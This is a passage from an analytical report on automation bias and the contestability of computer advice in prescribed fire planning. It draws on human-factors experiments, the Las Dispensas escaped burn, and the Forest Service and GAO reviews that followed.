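In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool, much as an airport screener looks for a weapon. Volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did, a pattern known as the low-prevalence effect. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued in 2007 that many of these misses were hasty key presses, because the effect largely disappeared when they let people correct their last response.

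Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe later slipped known cancer cases into a working clinic's ordinary flow of mammograms, where cancer is rare, and radiologists missed 30 percent of them. In a test set where half of the cases had cancer, radiologists missed 12 percent. Haste doesn't seem to explain this result. A technical reviewer who almost never sees a dangerously wrong burn plan does a similar search, though a plan takes far longer to read than an X-ray and a missing calculation leaves nothing to spot.

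Rarity also distorts what people learn about risk. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev offered students a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 36 percent took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who had to learn the odds by pressing buttons to sample the outcomes.

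Small samples explain much of this. Students typically tried each option about seven times, and the chance of seven draws without the large loss is

0.9^7 ≈ 0.48

so nearly half would never have seen it. That is close to the 53 percent chance, worked out earlier, that a burn boss gets through 400 burns without an escape. In this respect, a long career of burning teaches about as much as seven presses of a button.

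Publishing the true odds may not fix this. Tomás Lejarraga and Cleotilde Gonzalez found in 2011 that people who had both a written description of the odds and their own results relied mostly on their results. A burn boss could know the national escape rate and still judge the risk by 400 days without an escape.

People can treat near misses as successes, which makes them less useful as warnings even though they are more common than disasters. In 2008 Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people judged the manager of a space mission about as favourably after a near miss as after a clean success. In a second experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a possible storm. Those who had learned of earlier near misses took more risk, because the good outcomes made the danger feel smaller.

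How people react to a near miss depends on what they notice about it. Dillon and Tinsley, in later work with Matthew Cronin, found that people became more careful if the story drew attention to how close the damage had come. The district that lit the Calf Canyon piles could have taken its 2017 near miss as reassurance or as a warning.

### Why people also abandon good advice

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. A statistical model made the same forecasts more accurately. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. People forgave similar or larger mistakes more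 readily when a person made them.

This and its apparent opposite, automation bias, can both result from what people happen to see. Dietvorst's participants saw errors straight away, because every forecast is a little off. Someone using a tool that fails once in several hundred uses, and whose results take months to appear, mostly sees it work. Early impressions also have a lasting influence. In a study that Romeo and Conti describe, people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first underestimated it.

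Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson also found in 2006 that people lost more trust in an aid when it failed on something they found easy. A burn boss can see at once that a predicted flame length is wrong for the grass in front of them, and may stop trusting the program as a result. An error about the fuel outside the boundary could matter far more without reducing their trust.

People also accept advice more readily when it agrees with what they already think. Three of the studies in Romeo and Conti's review found this pattern instead of a general tendency to follow the machine. A technical specialist told Toman and colleagues much the same about fire crews: "If we tell them something that they already have concluded, they love it."

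Frequent warnings can reduce trust even without a memorable failure. The same interviewees described "red flag fatigue" in places where official warnings of dangerous fire weather stay in force for much of the summer. One interviewee thought first-year firefighters were particularly likely to stop paying attention.

### Experiments with fire managers

Several experiments have tested how fire managers weigh risks and forecasts, but none included a computer that gave wrong advice. In 2011 Robyn Wilson and colleagues presented choices to 206 Forest Service staff with authority over wildfires. The staff picked the safe option more often when the wording described outcomes as gains. They also tended to reduce short-term risk while accepting more long-term risk, and those who normally suppressed fires tended to choose suppression again. More experienced staff focused less on the short term but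 were more inclined to stick to their usual approach.

In 2015 Michael Hand and colleagues asked federal managers to choose between pairs of strategies. Each strategy had a good and a bad outcome with stated probabilities, and the outcomes differed in cost, property damage and firefighters' exposure to fatal aircraft accidents. The managers didn't weigh outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, so their choices didn't always minimise the expected losses. Information about the risk of deaths led them to choose less exposure to aircraft accidents, but it made the distorted weighting worse. The managers read the odds on a page, and Hertwig's results suggest that they might treat the same odds quite differently after learning them from a career of fires.

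The US Joint Fire Science Program funded an experiment on weather forecasts. Toman and colleagues invited 669 Forest Service fire management officers, and 182 completed it. They had worked in fire for 24 years on average. All read the same deliberately ambiguous wildfire scenario, and 68 percent preferred to attack the fire indirectly, from a distance.

The researchers then told 103 of the managers, chosen at random, that the first team had used indirect attack for 48 hours, and told the other 79 that it had used direct attack. Each manager saw sets of conditions that varied in five ways and decided when to switch tactics. One of the five was the energy release component, an index of how much heat the available fuel could give off.

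To score a factor's importance, the researchers measured how far its best and worst levels moved each manager's preference, as a share of the movement from all five factors. The average scores add up to 100:

| Factor | Switching from indirect to direct attack | Switching from direct to indirect attack |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the fire season | 37.4 | 23.2 |
| Forecast rain | 18.7 | 31.5 |
| Forecast wind | 19.3 | 12.4 |
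| Energy release component | 16.2 | 22.0 |
| Forecast humidity | 8.4 | 11.0 |

Managers were most willing to move in close early in the season, with rain expected and little wind. They preferred to pull back late in the season when no rain was forecast. The three weather forecasts together accounted for about half the weight in both groups' decisions, so experienced managers use forecasts when the choice is still open.

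The results also show that the managers' trust did not match their reliance. They trusted humidity forecasts more than rain or wind forecasts, but humidity forecasts influenced them least. This could be sensible if rain and wind matter more to the choice of tactics. The scores also depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. The managers' doubts about wind forecasts were reasonable, because Toman and colleagues cite a 2018 test in which the official forecasts tended to be about 15 percent too low once winds passed roughly 9 miles per hour.

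In some scenarios, such as rain forecast after the early season, managers in both groups tended to keep doing whatever the first team had done. The researchers couldn't tell whether the managers thought switching wasn't worth the trouble or had no preference. A similar tendency may have contributed to the repeated approvals at Dragon Bravo.

### How much carries over to a burn

Lay people or online workers took part in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, so the results may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't find it had experts doing tasks from their own field. Five of the nine that found it used online workers who had no stake in the answer and earned more by working quickly.

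A burn planner has a stake in the outcome and usually knows the land. But wrong advice cut the accuracy of even the most experienced mammogram readers by almost half. Expertise in fire may also give little protection against software errors. Many people who could run a burn well might not notice that a plan used the fire's forward speed as the speed a crew needed.

The rarity of errors is harder to reproduce in an experiment. In their first experiment, Kokje and colleagues showed 80 people 160 pairs of faces each, with 12 wrong AI predictions per person. If the AI had failed as rarely as burns escape, it would have made about 20 wrong predictions in total, and 77 percent of participants would have seen none. Researchers make failures common because they need enough of them to analyze. The monitoring and visual-search experiments suggest that people would catch a smaller share of failures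 if they were rarer, but we can't tell from these experiments how much smaller that share would be for a burn plan.

Feedback also differs. Dietvorst's participants found out quickly how good each forecast was, while those in Kokje's first experiment never found out. A burn boss learns some outcomes quickly, some slowly and some never, and an hour-long experiment can't show how trust develops over years of such feedback.

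Finally, a burn boss or administrator is accountable for the result. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of automation bias seems to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. But in a hiring study reviewed by Romeo and Conti, stressing that people were responsible for the decision had no significant effect, while telling them that the AI could make mistakes led them to check its recommendations more thoroughly.

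## Designs that let people contest a recommendation

If an agency can't rely on experience or accountability to make people check a computer's advice, it can still change how it presents that advice. It could have the burn boss commit to an answer before seeing the program's, show a confidence level with each recommendation, or let a planner correct a doubtful input and see whether the recommendation changes. Researchers have tested several such designs, mostly on tasks very different from fire management, and the designs tend to help people catch only some of the wrong advice.

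### Contesting advice is more than refusing it

In *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues describe contestable systems as ones that stay open and responsive to disputes throughout their life cycle. A contestable recommendation for a burn would let a person see its inputs and assumptions, challenge any of them, and get a different result if the challenge is sound.

An explanation alone doesn't let people contest a recommendation. A planner might read that a program predicts low flames because the fuel is needle litter, know that the fuel is really grass, and have nowhere to enter the correction.

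A power of veto is not enough either, because it can stop a burn without correcting the plan. The burn boss at Las Dispensas could have called off the burn at any time, but the plan would still have specified 18 people on the next suitable day. A veto also takes more confidence than a challenge, because whoever stops a burn has to defend that decision, whereas questioning the fuel model only requires a reason to think it might be wrong.

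Designers of contestable systems recommend five features: limits on what the system can do alone, controls that let operators correct or override a result, explanations, a way to request human review, and documentation that outsiders can examine. They want the explanations to cover the organisation's rules as well as the software's calculations. Explaining the rules would have mattered at Las Dispensas, where people misused the output of software that worked.

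Much of this work concerns people who challenge an automated decision after it has affected them. They can ask for a new decision, but a resident whose house has burned down can't get the old one reversed. The resident can still seek compensation and an account of what happened, and the account requires the inputs, rules and software version used on the day of the decision. WFDSS already keeps published decisions, but an agency that retrains a model every season would also have to keep the model's old versions.

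Residents can help more while the fire is still small. At Lower North Fork, dispatchers explained away some of the residents' correct reports of smoke. If someone had been required to check every such report in person, residents would have had a real chance to contest the assumption that the burn was under control.

Operators challenge a recommendation before anyone acts on it, and most of the experiments study this kind of challenge. The experiments test single features because, as Alfrink and colleagues note, little of what is known about contestable design has been evaluated with practitioners.

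### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing step is an interruption that makes someone reason before accepting advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". The go/no-go checklist for a prescribed burn does a similar job.

The best-known test with AI is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021). Researchers showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested an answer and explained it, but on a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to replace. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button, or wait 30 seconds before seeing it. The table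 shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answer where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI where it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing steps more than tripled the share of right answers, but people who never saw the advice still did much better. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the figures, people with a forcing step were right on about 67 percent of the meals where the AI was right, compared with about 72 percent for people who saw the advice at once. They seem to have rejected a little more good advice and caught more of the bad.

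Whether that exchange suits fire depends on how often the advice is wrong and how much each mistake costs. Suppose a program wrongly recommends burning on one day in 625, the Forest Service's escape rate, and borrow the gain of 19 points and the loss of 5 from the meals. The forcing step is worthwhile if following the wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice by a factor of at least

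(0.05 × 624) ÷ (0.19 × 1) ≈ 164

In the earlier illustration, the harm from an escape was 500 times the benefit of a burn, so the step would be worthwhile. But people would probably catch a smaller share of errors this rare, and nobody knows whether percentages from a nutrition task apply to burn plans.

The face-matching experiment described earlier found a similar trade-off. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also cites an experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the advice from the start.

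*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* notes that people have often found the most effective of these steps frustrating or cumbersome. In the meal experiment, the participants who trusted the system more and wanted to use it more did worse when it was wrong. An agency that chose its software based on user satisfaction surveys could therefore end up with the version that leaves users most exposed to its errors.

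A planned burn allows a forcing step that takes little effort. The technical reviewer could estimate the crew size before opening the planner's calculations. At Las Dispensas, a reviewer who had already written down 40 would have had to ask where the planner's 18 came from.

### Confidence scores

People could rely on advice more selectively if they knew when the program was unsure. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people logic puzzles and an AI that attached a confidence score to each recommendation. People's accuracy improved by 20 percent when the scores were well calibrated, but by only 2 percent when they were badly calibrated.

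High confidence scores led people to accept wrong recommendations (overreliance), and badly calibrated low scores led them to reject correct ones (underreliance).

An agency can check the calibration of humidity forecasts within a season or two, because the outcomes arrive daily, but escapes are so rare that checking forecasts of them would take thousands of burns.

If a program displayed "99.8 percent safe", nobody could check that number for years, and Fregosi and colleagues' results suggest that people would act on it anyway. It would be more honest to show confidence only for quantities the agency has tested, such as wind and humidity, and to describe the rest in words.

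### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

Warnings take less work than any of these designs. Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports three experiments in which people judged whether dark or light cells were in the majority in pictures of fictitious tissue samples. An AI advised them on 60 samples and was right on 50. All ten errors were on one kind of sample, with a 60–40 split between the colours, much as a fuel model might be fine in timber and always wrong in grass.

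In the first experiment, people who read that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time misclassified 13 percent of those ten samples. The error rate was 20 percent for people who read that the AI was right 80 percent of the time, and 29 percent for people who read neither. Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the advised samples. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make errors cut mistakes on the ten samples from about 30 to 17 percent.

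The third experiment repeated the general warning and added a group who worked without the AI. This time the warning made little difference while the AI was giving advice:

| Mistakes on the kind of sample the AI got wrong | While the AI advised the other two groups | After the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice, with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| AI advice, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| No AI advice | 4% | 6% |

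Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helped people stop copying the AI's error once they were working alone. The evidence is thin, since the two advised groups didn't differ significantly at that stage either. The harm from the advice is much clearer. People almost never made this mistake on their own, but they made it about a third of the time with the AI's advice.

More than 80 percent of the advised participants in the third experiment also said they had noticed the AI making mistakes, and on average they put its error rate at about 20 percent, close to the true 17. So a burn boss could know quite accurately how often a program fails and still repeatedly make the same error by following its advice. A warning would be more useful if it named the condition that makes the program fail, for example "this model has no grass in it", but Vicente and Matute didn't test a warning that specific.

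### Do explanations make decisions worse?

Explanations should help people catch bad advice, because a bad reason is easier to spot than a bad number. But they can also make the program look competent even when its advice is bad.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether 12 used cars were worth more than $15,000. Participants answered, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answers. About half of them also saw how much each feature of the car, such as its age, had contributed to the recommendation. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time.

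On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once in 12 cars, and from wrong to right 0.6 times. Matschak and colleagues then used a statistical model to trace how explanations might affect the harmful switches. People who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. Transparency was directly associated with fewer harmful switches, but it also went with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger feeling that the AI was responsible for the outcome, and both of these went with more harmful switches. In the model, the second effect outweighed the first:

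−0.255 + 0.428 = +0.173

This is weaker evidence against explanations than it appears. The researchers assigned the explanations at random, but they measured transparency, trust and feelings of responsibility with a questionnaire after the task. People might have reported trusting the AI because they had followed it a lot. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was only 0.105, and with 200 people, chance would produce a correlation at least that large about one time in seven. The experiment suggests how explanations could do harm but doesn't establish that they did.

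Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 meta-analysis which found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. The type of explanation may matter more than whether there is one. A list of the features that most influenced a prediction gives people reasons to believe it. A counterfactual explanation shows how the output would change if an input were different. For example, a crew told that the recommendation would switch to "don't burn" if there were grass under the trees would know to check for grass.

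### Information without a recommendation

Some researchers would have the AI organise the evidence without making a recommendation, so that people reach their own conclusions. Most fire software already does roughly this, since programs such as BehavePlus and FSPro don't recommend actions.

Mastrianni and colleagues tested the idea in emergency medicine, where decisions are about as rushed as in the first hour of a wildfire. They worked with physicians to design a display for treating injured children, then gave 35 doctors and other medical providers 12 simulated cases. Participants had limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases they had no AI support, in others a summary of the important patient information, and in others the summary plus a recommendation that was occasionally wrong.

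Participants made more correct decisions with the summary and recommendation than with no support. The summary alone brought no significant improvement. But the difference between the two kinds of support wasn't significant either, so the experiment doesn't show that the recommendation caused the improvement. With only 35 participants, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the summary alone.

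The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many participants had already formed a view, so it also worked as a forcing step. Neither kind of support slowed decisions. Participants disagreed strongly about the recommendations. Some liked having a check on their judgement, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance and could bias them.

Leaving out the recommendation might still be better for learning. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment on nutrition in which people who saw only the AI's explanations learned more than people with no AI, while people who received a recommendation after deciding did not. This matters in fire management, where people learn so little from outcomes. But information can mislead as badly as a recommendation. At Las Dispensas, the spread rate of 22.8 chains per hour was only information, and people based a crew size on it.

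### Questions and counter-evidence

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* recommends, but does not test, two tools that prompt users to question a system's advice. A reflection machine asks the user questions, such as why the system reached its conclusion, what it might have overlooked, and what else could explain the evidence. A defeater is a signal that a particular piece of advice may be wrong. It can cast doubt on the data behind the advice ("undercutting") or offer evidence for a different conclusion ("rebutting").

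The paper recommends rebutting defeaters over undercutting ones as a remedy for automation bias. In its medical example, a system diagnoses one condition from a scan, and the defeater is a display of laboratory results that point to another. At Las Dispensas, a wind reading from the southwest would have rebutted the forecast of a northwest wind. But undercutting defeaters seem at least as useful for fire, because so many errors start in the inputs. A program could compare the planner's fuel models with the national vegetation map and flag the missing grass without predicting how the burn would turn out.

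A reflection machine could also mislead people. The paper argues that people have less to defer to because the machine asks questions and doesn't supply facts. That helps, but questions also direct attention. A burn boss who has answered five good questions about fuel moisture may feel that the plan has been thoroughly checked, even though nobody has asked about the crew.

The paper also argues that if people must justify any departure from a system's output, they gradually stop challenging it, because disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing. In fire management, both WFDSS and the burn-planning rules have this imbalance. Matschak and colleagues suggest asking for a reason when someone drops their own first answer in favour of the AI's. Users may resent this, as ophthalmologists did when a system prompted them to justify certain decisions.

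### A wildfire game that removes the worst choices

The designs so far try to make people better at judging advice. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, instead had an AI remove the choices it rated worst and let a person pick from the rest. They tested this on a wildfire, though only in a simple computer game.

The game takes place on a grid of 100 tiles, some of them on fire. On each turn the player puts out one burning tile, then the fire may spread. Each burning tile may ignite a healthy neighbour, with a chance ranging from 10 percent if the neighbour has one tree to 90 percent if it has nine. A burning tile that the player leaves alone burns out after three turns. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left.

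The AI is a neural network that the researchers trained on 150,000 simulated games. It gives every burning tile a score for how much good it would do to put that tile out. The system rescales these so that the best tile scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The best tile is always available, and another tile is available if

its score + *W* ≥ 1 − *ε*

Here *ε* (epsilon) sets how much freedom the player has, and *W* is a small random boost, typically about 0.01. Suppose four tiles score 1, 0.93, 0.85 and 0. If *ε* is 0.10 and *W* is 0.01, the player can choose only tiles that score at least 0.89, which are the first two. The other two appear faded. If *ε* is 1, every tile is available and the player is in effect playing alone. If *ε* is 0, the AI makes almost all the choices.

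Straitouri and colleagues recruited 1,600 people online, who played ten games each under various values of *ε*. They measured performance by a reward that fell by one for each tile that caught fire, with later losses slightly discounted. At the best *ε*, around 0.1, the average reward was 29.65 percent better than for people playing alone and 2.31 percent better than for the AI alone.

The gain over the AI is impressive because the AI was much better than the players. People evidently improved on the AI's play when they chose among moves that it rated as nearly equal. The 2.31 percent figure may be slightly too high, though, if the researchers used the same games to pick the best setting and to calculate the figure.

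An advantage of this approach is that overseers don't need to know when to trust the AI, but somebody has to find the right value of *ε*. The researchers' method starts with the whole range from 0 to 1, tries the midpoint of each half, drops any interval that does clearly worse, and splits what remains. This works because a small change in *ε* changes the average reward only slightly. The researchers demonstrated the method with a budget of 30,000 games, each with a score at the end. The Forest Service would need more than six years to light that many burns, and nearly all of them would have the same result.

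The system also gives players almost no way to contest its recommendations. A player who thinks the AI has misjudged a faded tile can't select it, ask why the system excluded it, or correct anything. In the game this does little harm on average, because the AI trained on the same kind of fire that it later faced and had accurate information about the forest. Real fire software may have the wrong vegetation data. If the AI's map omitted the grass, the system might remove the options that a person standing in the grass would choose. Rescaling the scores hides this problem, since the top option always scores 1 even when all the options are bad or the AI has never trained on a similar fire.

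Straitouri and colleagues call the game a toy, and say that a version for high-stakes use would have to account for safety. For a planned burn, one obvious rule is that the system may never remove the option "don't burn today". Wildfires don't have such an obviously safe option, because attacking a fire can kill firefighters and holding back can let it destroy a town. A contestable version could leave the excluded options visible and let a manager restore one by correcting an input, after which the system would recalculate the whole set. Managers would sometimes restore bad options, so part of the 30 percent gain would probably disappear, though nobody has tested how much.

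### A contestable page for Las Dispensas

Suppose the crew at Las Dispensas had received a one-page recommendation at 11:00 on 6 April 2022, half an hour before the test fire. It might have begun, "Burn Unit 10 today. The plan requires 18 people and 31 are here." It would then list the inputs, the source and age of each, and anything on record that conflicted with them.

| Input | What the plan relied on | Source and age | Conflicting evidence |
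|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Needle litter, pine, mixed conifer and some slash | Planner's choice, over two years old | Grass on the 2014 vegetation map, and debris up to two feet deep since summer 2021 |
| Crew size | 18 people | Complexity analysis, citing CONTAIN runs | No such runs on file |
| Wind | From the northwest | Site forecast | From the southwest at 11:00 |
| Humidity | At least 12 percent | Prescription | That morning's forecast of a 9 to 13 percent minimum |
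| Living needles | No limit | Samples three days old | Moisture down 19 points since mid-March, to 94 percent |
| Backup crews | Available if the fire escapes | Burn plan | At a training event about 70 miles away |

Below the table, the page would show the input most likely to reverse the recommendation. The plan matched 18 people to 22.8 chains of fireline per hour, so at the same rate 31 people could build about 39. By the plan's own reasoning, the crew was large enough as long as a fire outside the line spread at less than 39 chains per hour. At the top of the permitted wind range, fire spreads at about 36 chains per hour in heavy slash, just under the limit, and at 114 in grass, nearly three times the limit. The page could therefore read, "This recommendation reverses if grass will carry the fire", and someone could check the grass on site.

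The strongest case against burning would come next, in two or three sentences: "Grass could carry an escaped fire five times as fast as the plan assumes. The backup crews are more than an hour away. Humidity will probably fall below the limit, and the wind already differs from what the plan depends on."

Finally, the page would name someone who had to answer each challenge before ignition. The technical reviewer might handle challenges to the fuel models and the crew size, and the burn boss those about the wind. This requirement makes the page contestable. When people raised doubts about the debris the day before the burn, nobody had to rerun the numbers. The person who answers also needs the authority to delay the burn until the new result is ready. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites an experiment in which accountability reduced errors only when people were accountable for their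 accuracy or overall performance. A reviewer who is accountable only for whether the form is complete might do no better than the reviewer in 2019.

The page would have revealed the missing grass, the missing computer runs and the distant backup. It would have revealed the debris only if someone had recorded it, because the 2014 map couldn't show it.

The page would not have directly exposed the worst mistake in the arithmetic, which was to ignore the fire's growth along its flanks. That mistake was in the method, so it could remain even if every input was correct. With both flanks counted, 31 people could handle a fire spreading at no more than about 20 chains per hour, so the crew was too small even for the planner's own figure of 22.8. The page would have revealed this only if someone had objected that the CONTAIN runs were missing and the runs had then been done.

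There were other problems that no page could have fixed. The crew already had the humidity forecast and could see the smoke drifting the wrong way. Listing those facts again might have prompted someone to speak up, or it might have only added another sheet to sign for people under pressure to catch up. The poorly chosen test fire and the missed weather checks came later in the day.

Hindsight also makes it easy to design a page that catches known errors. A fair trial would therefore have to include pages for uneventful burns and hide the outcomes from reviewers, as in the case-control study proposed earlier.

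### Delay, false alarms and bad overrides

The most common practical objection is that fires move too fast for people to contest a recommendation. This is a serious problem for the first attack on a wildfire, and *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* argues for reflection machines only where people have at least a little time to think. But the plan for Las Dispensas was more than two years old when the crew used it, so there had been plenty of time to challenge the fuel models. Wildfire managers can likewise challenge a map of control lines in winter. On the day itself, the page could show only the few inputs that change by the hour. Mastrianni and colleagues' displays didn't slow down decisions in simulated emergencies, which is mildly reassuring, but reading a display takes less time than rerunning a fire model.

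A challenge can also delay a prescribed burn past the last suitable day of the season. An agency could limit such delays by setting a deadline for answering each challenge and having one of its few capable analysts on call on burn days.

A page full of conflicting evidence could also teach people to ignore it. Suppose a program runs ten independent checks on a plan, and each one wrongly flags 5 percent of sound plans. The share of sound plans with at least one false flag is

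1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

or 40 percent. Reviewers would soon learn to click past the flags. The agency could reduce the number by showing a flag only if a plausible correction to the input would reverse the recommendation. Grass at Las Dispensas would pass that test, while a fuel load that was 10 percent too low usually wouldn't. This filter has a weakness, because it depends on the same calculation that may be wrong. By the plan's faulty arithmetic, heavy slash at 36 chains per hour fell just inside the limit, so the program would not have flagged the debris.

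The last objection is that people's corrections may be worse than the advice. Players in the wildfire game did much worse alone than the AI did, and clinicians in the studies described earlier often stuck to wrong answers when the AI was right. If a program's advice is nearly always sound, most challenges to it will be mistaken, even from capable people. Suppose a program recommends 100 burns, one of them wrongly, and staff object to five, including the bad one. If each objection works as a veto, the agency loses four good burns to prevent one bad one, which may be worth it but will be unpopular. If objections trigger a recalculation instead, the agency uses a few hours of an analyst's time and can still light the four good burns.

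This only works if people have to support a correction with evidence, such as a photograph of the grass or a new wind reading. Otherwise a manager could alter the inputs until the program gave the recommendation they wanted, as some already do with the ratings in WFDSS. The program should therefore keep the original recommendation beside the revised one, and record who changed the input and why. A manager who wanted to burn could still overstate the fuel moisture, but the approver would see that the program had first recommended waiting.

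## Checks that do not wait for a catastrophe

Showing an approver both the original and the revised recommendation helps only if the approver has time to read them and the authority to stop the burn. Somebody also has to check, within a season or two, whether the AI's advice was good. Agencies tend to review such arrangements after a disaster. On 20 May 2022, six weeks after the Las Dispensas burn escaped, Forest Service chief Randy Moore paused all prescribed burning on the national forests and ordered a review of the whole burning programme.

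### Seven conditions for burning again

A U.S. Forest Service review team read reports on escaped prescribed fires going back 20 years or more. It found that people had misused fire models for lack of training and often didn't know how uncertain the output was. Most of the reports described fire that burned much more intensely than expected, particularly near the hot, dry and windy limits of the prescription. Some crews started early in the day to stay clear of those limits, but conditions reached them sooner than planned.

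Moore let burning resume in September 2022 on seven conditions.

| | Requirement | Bearing on advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recheck every existing plan and its complexity rating against current conditions, and have the administrator certify it | Direct: replaces old inputs |
| 2 | Brief the administrator, the local line officer, the burn boss and whoever is responsible for wildfire response together, then confer again at set points, such as after the test fire | Indirect: more people can question the advice |
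| 3 | Authorise ignition for one day at a time | Direct: the approval rests on that day's forecast |
| 4 | Confirm on site that the authorisation still holds, and assess the crew's fatigue, experience and pressure to burn | Direct: compares the plan with the site |
| 5 | Have the approving official on the forest for every high-complexity burn, and a line officer there for 30 to 40 percent of moderate ones | Indirect: an official can respond as the fire develops |
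| 6 | Go over the review's findings with all prescribed-fire staff before burning resumes | Slight: staff hear how earlier errors happened |
| 7 | Appoint one person nationally to oversee and report on progress | None |

The third condition made the largest change to daily practice. Previously, an administrator's authorisation to ignite could last up to a year. Now the administrator must consider drought, the fuel outside the boundary and the forecast for the week or more after ignition and, for a moderate- or high-complexity burn, confirm that backup crews can arrive within 30 minutes.

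The 30-minute rule alone would have stopped the Las Dispensas burn, because its backup crews were about 70 miles away. The first condition might not have caught the missing grass, because a plan needs a new technical review only if it has changed. A planner who rechecks a faulty plan and sees nothing to change can send it straight to the administrator.

None of the seven conditions requires anyone to record how the model's predictions compared with the fire. The reviewers noted that records of burn-day activities were often incomplete, so in many cases nobody could make the comparison afterwards either.

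### What the auditors found

Teresa Leger Fernández, who represents the burned area in Congress, asked for an independent audit, according to ABC News' *Review of prescribed fires finds gaps in key areas*. GAO found that the Forest Service had put all seven conditions in place through interim guidance by January 2023. In March 2024, the agency still had no date for making the changes permanent.

Staffing was the main difficulty. Officials from all four national forests that GAO selected said too few managers were qualified to authorise burns daily or attend them. Three of the four regions set up a virtual desk to find a qualified manager elsewhere. One region hired on-call contractors after finding that its staff needed more help interpreting fire behaviour, the kind of help Las Dispensas lacked.

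Some regions wanted looser rules. One was testing response times of 60 or 90 minutes for backup crews on low-risk burns, and another was drafting a proposal to require fewer daily authorisations for pile burns. Authorising each day of ignition does little to stop a pile from reigniting three months later, as happened at Calf Canyon. Patrols and heat-sensing flights matter more for that risk.

The review had also listed more than 40 further actions for the agency to consider, including better fire-behaviour models and a technical board to help burn bosses write plans. GAO found that the agency hadn't decided which actions it would carry out, or when. GAO recommended that the agency set goals and measures based on outcomes, plan the workforce, write an implementation plan, and assess what staff the reforms need. GAO lists all four recommendations as open on its website and will update them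 when it receives more information, so the agency may already have done some of the work.

GAO checked whether the Forest Service had carried out the reforms, not whether they had made burning safer. As the earlier calculations showed, it would take years of escape counts to find that out, so the agency needs something it can count sooner.

### A hundred burns, four checks each

A proxy outcome is a frequent, quickly observed result that people use to judge advice in place of the rare catastrophe. Prescribed burning has many. Before a burn, the plan and the forecast give figures for humidity, fuel moisture and flame length, and the planner can write down how many spot fires to expect. The crew can measure all four by evening.

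One burn teaches little. If the program predicted three-foot flames and the crew saw four, perhaps a gust came through. Over many burns, though, chance errors in both directions mostly cancel and a steady bias remains. The uncertainty left in the average is its standard error:

standard error = typical size of a single error ÷ √(number of burns)

Suppose an agency scores 100 burns and gets these results, which are invented. The last column shows how many standard errors the average is from zero, and chance alone rarely produces a value above two.

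| Check | Typical single error | Average error over 100 burns | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest humidity | 6 points | Forecast 0.5 points too high | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Moisture of fine dead fuel | 2 points | Prediction 0.1 points too high | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Flame length | 35% | Flames 20% longer than predicted | 3.5% | 5.7 |
| Spot fires per burn | 1.5 | 0.6 more than expected | 0.15 | 4.0 |

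The flames are clearly longer than the program predicts. The weather and moisture forecasts are accurate, so the error is probably in the fuel model or the spread equation. An escaped fire would have shown the agency only that something had gone wrong.

It wouldn't even need 100 burns. With the same allowance for false positives and missed effects as in the earlier comparison of two planning tools, a bias of this size takes about

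(2.8 × 35 ÷ 20)² ≈ 24 burns

to detect. Now suppose the same bias doubles the escape rate from 0.16 to 0.32 percent. The chance of seeing no escapes in 100 burns is 73 percent with the biased program and 85 percent with a sound one, so a clean record says almost nothing about which program the agency has.

A burn boss could do a rougher version by hand, counting the burns on which the flames were longer than predicted. The count should be about 50 in 100 for an unbiased program and would be about 72 for the biased one.

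Four checks on each of 100 burns are not worth 400 independent observations. A surprisingly dry afternoon lowers the humidity, dries the grass and lengthens the flames all at once. If the correlation between each pair of checks on the same burn is 0.5, the 400 carry about as much information as

400 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 160

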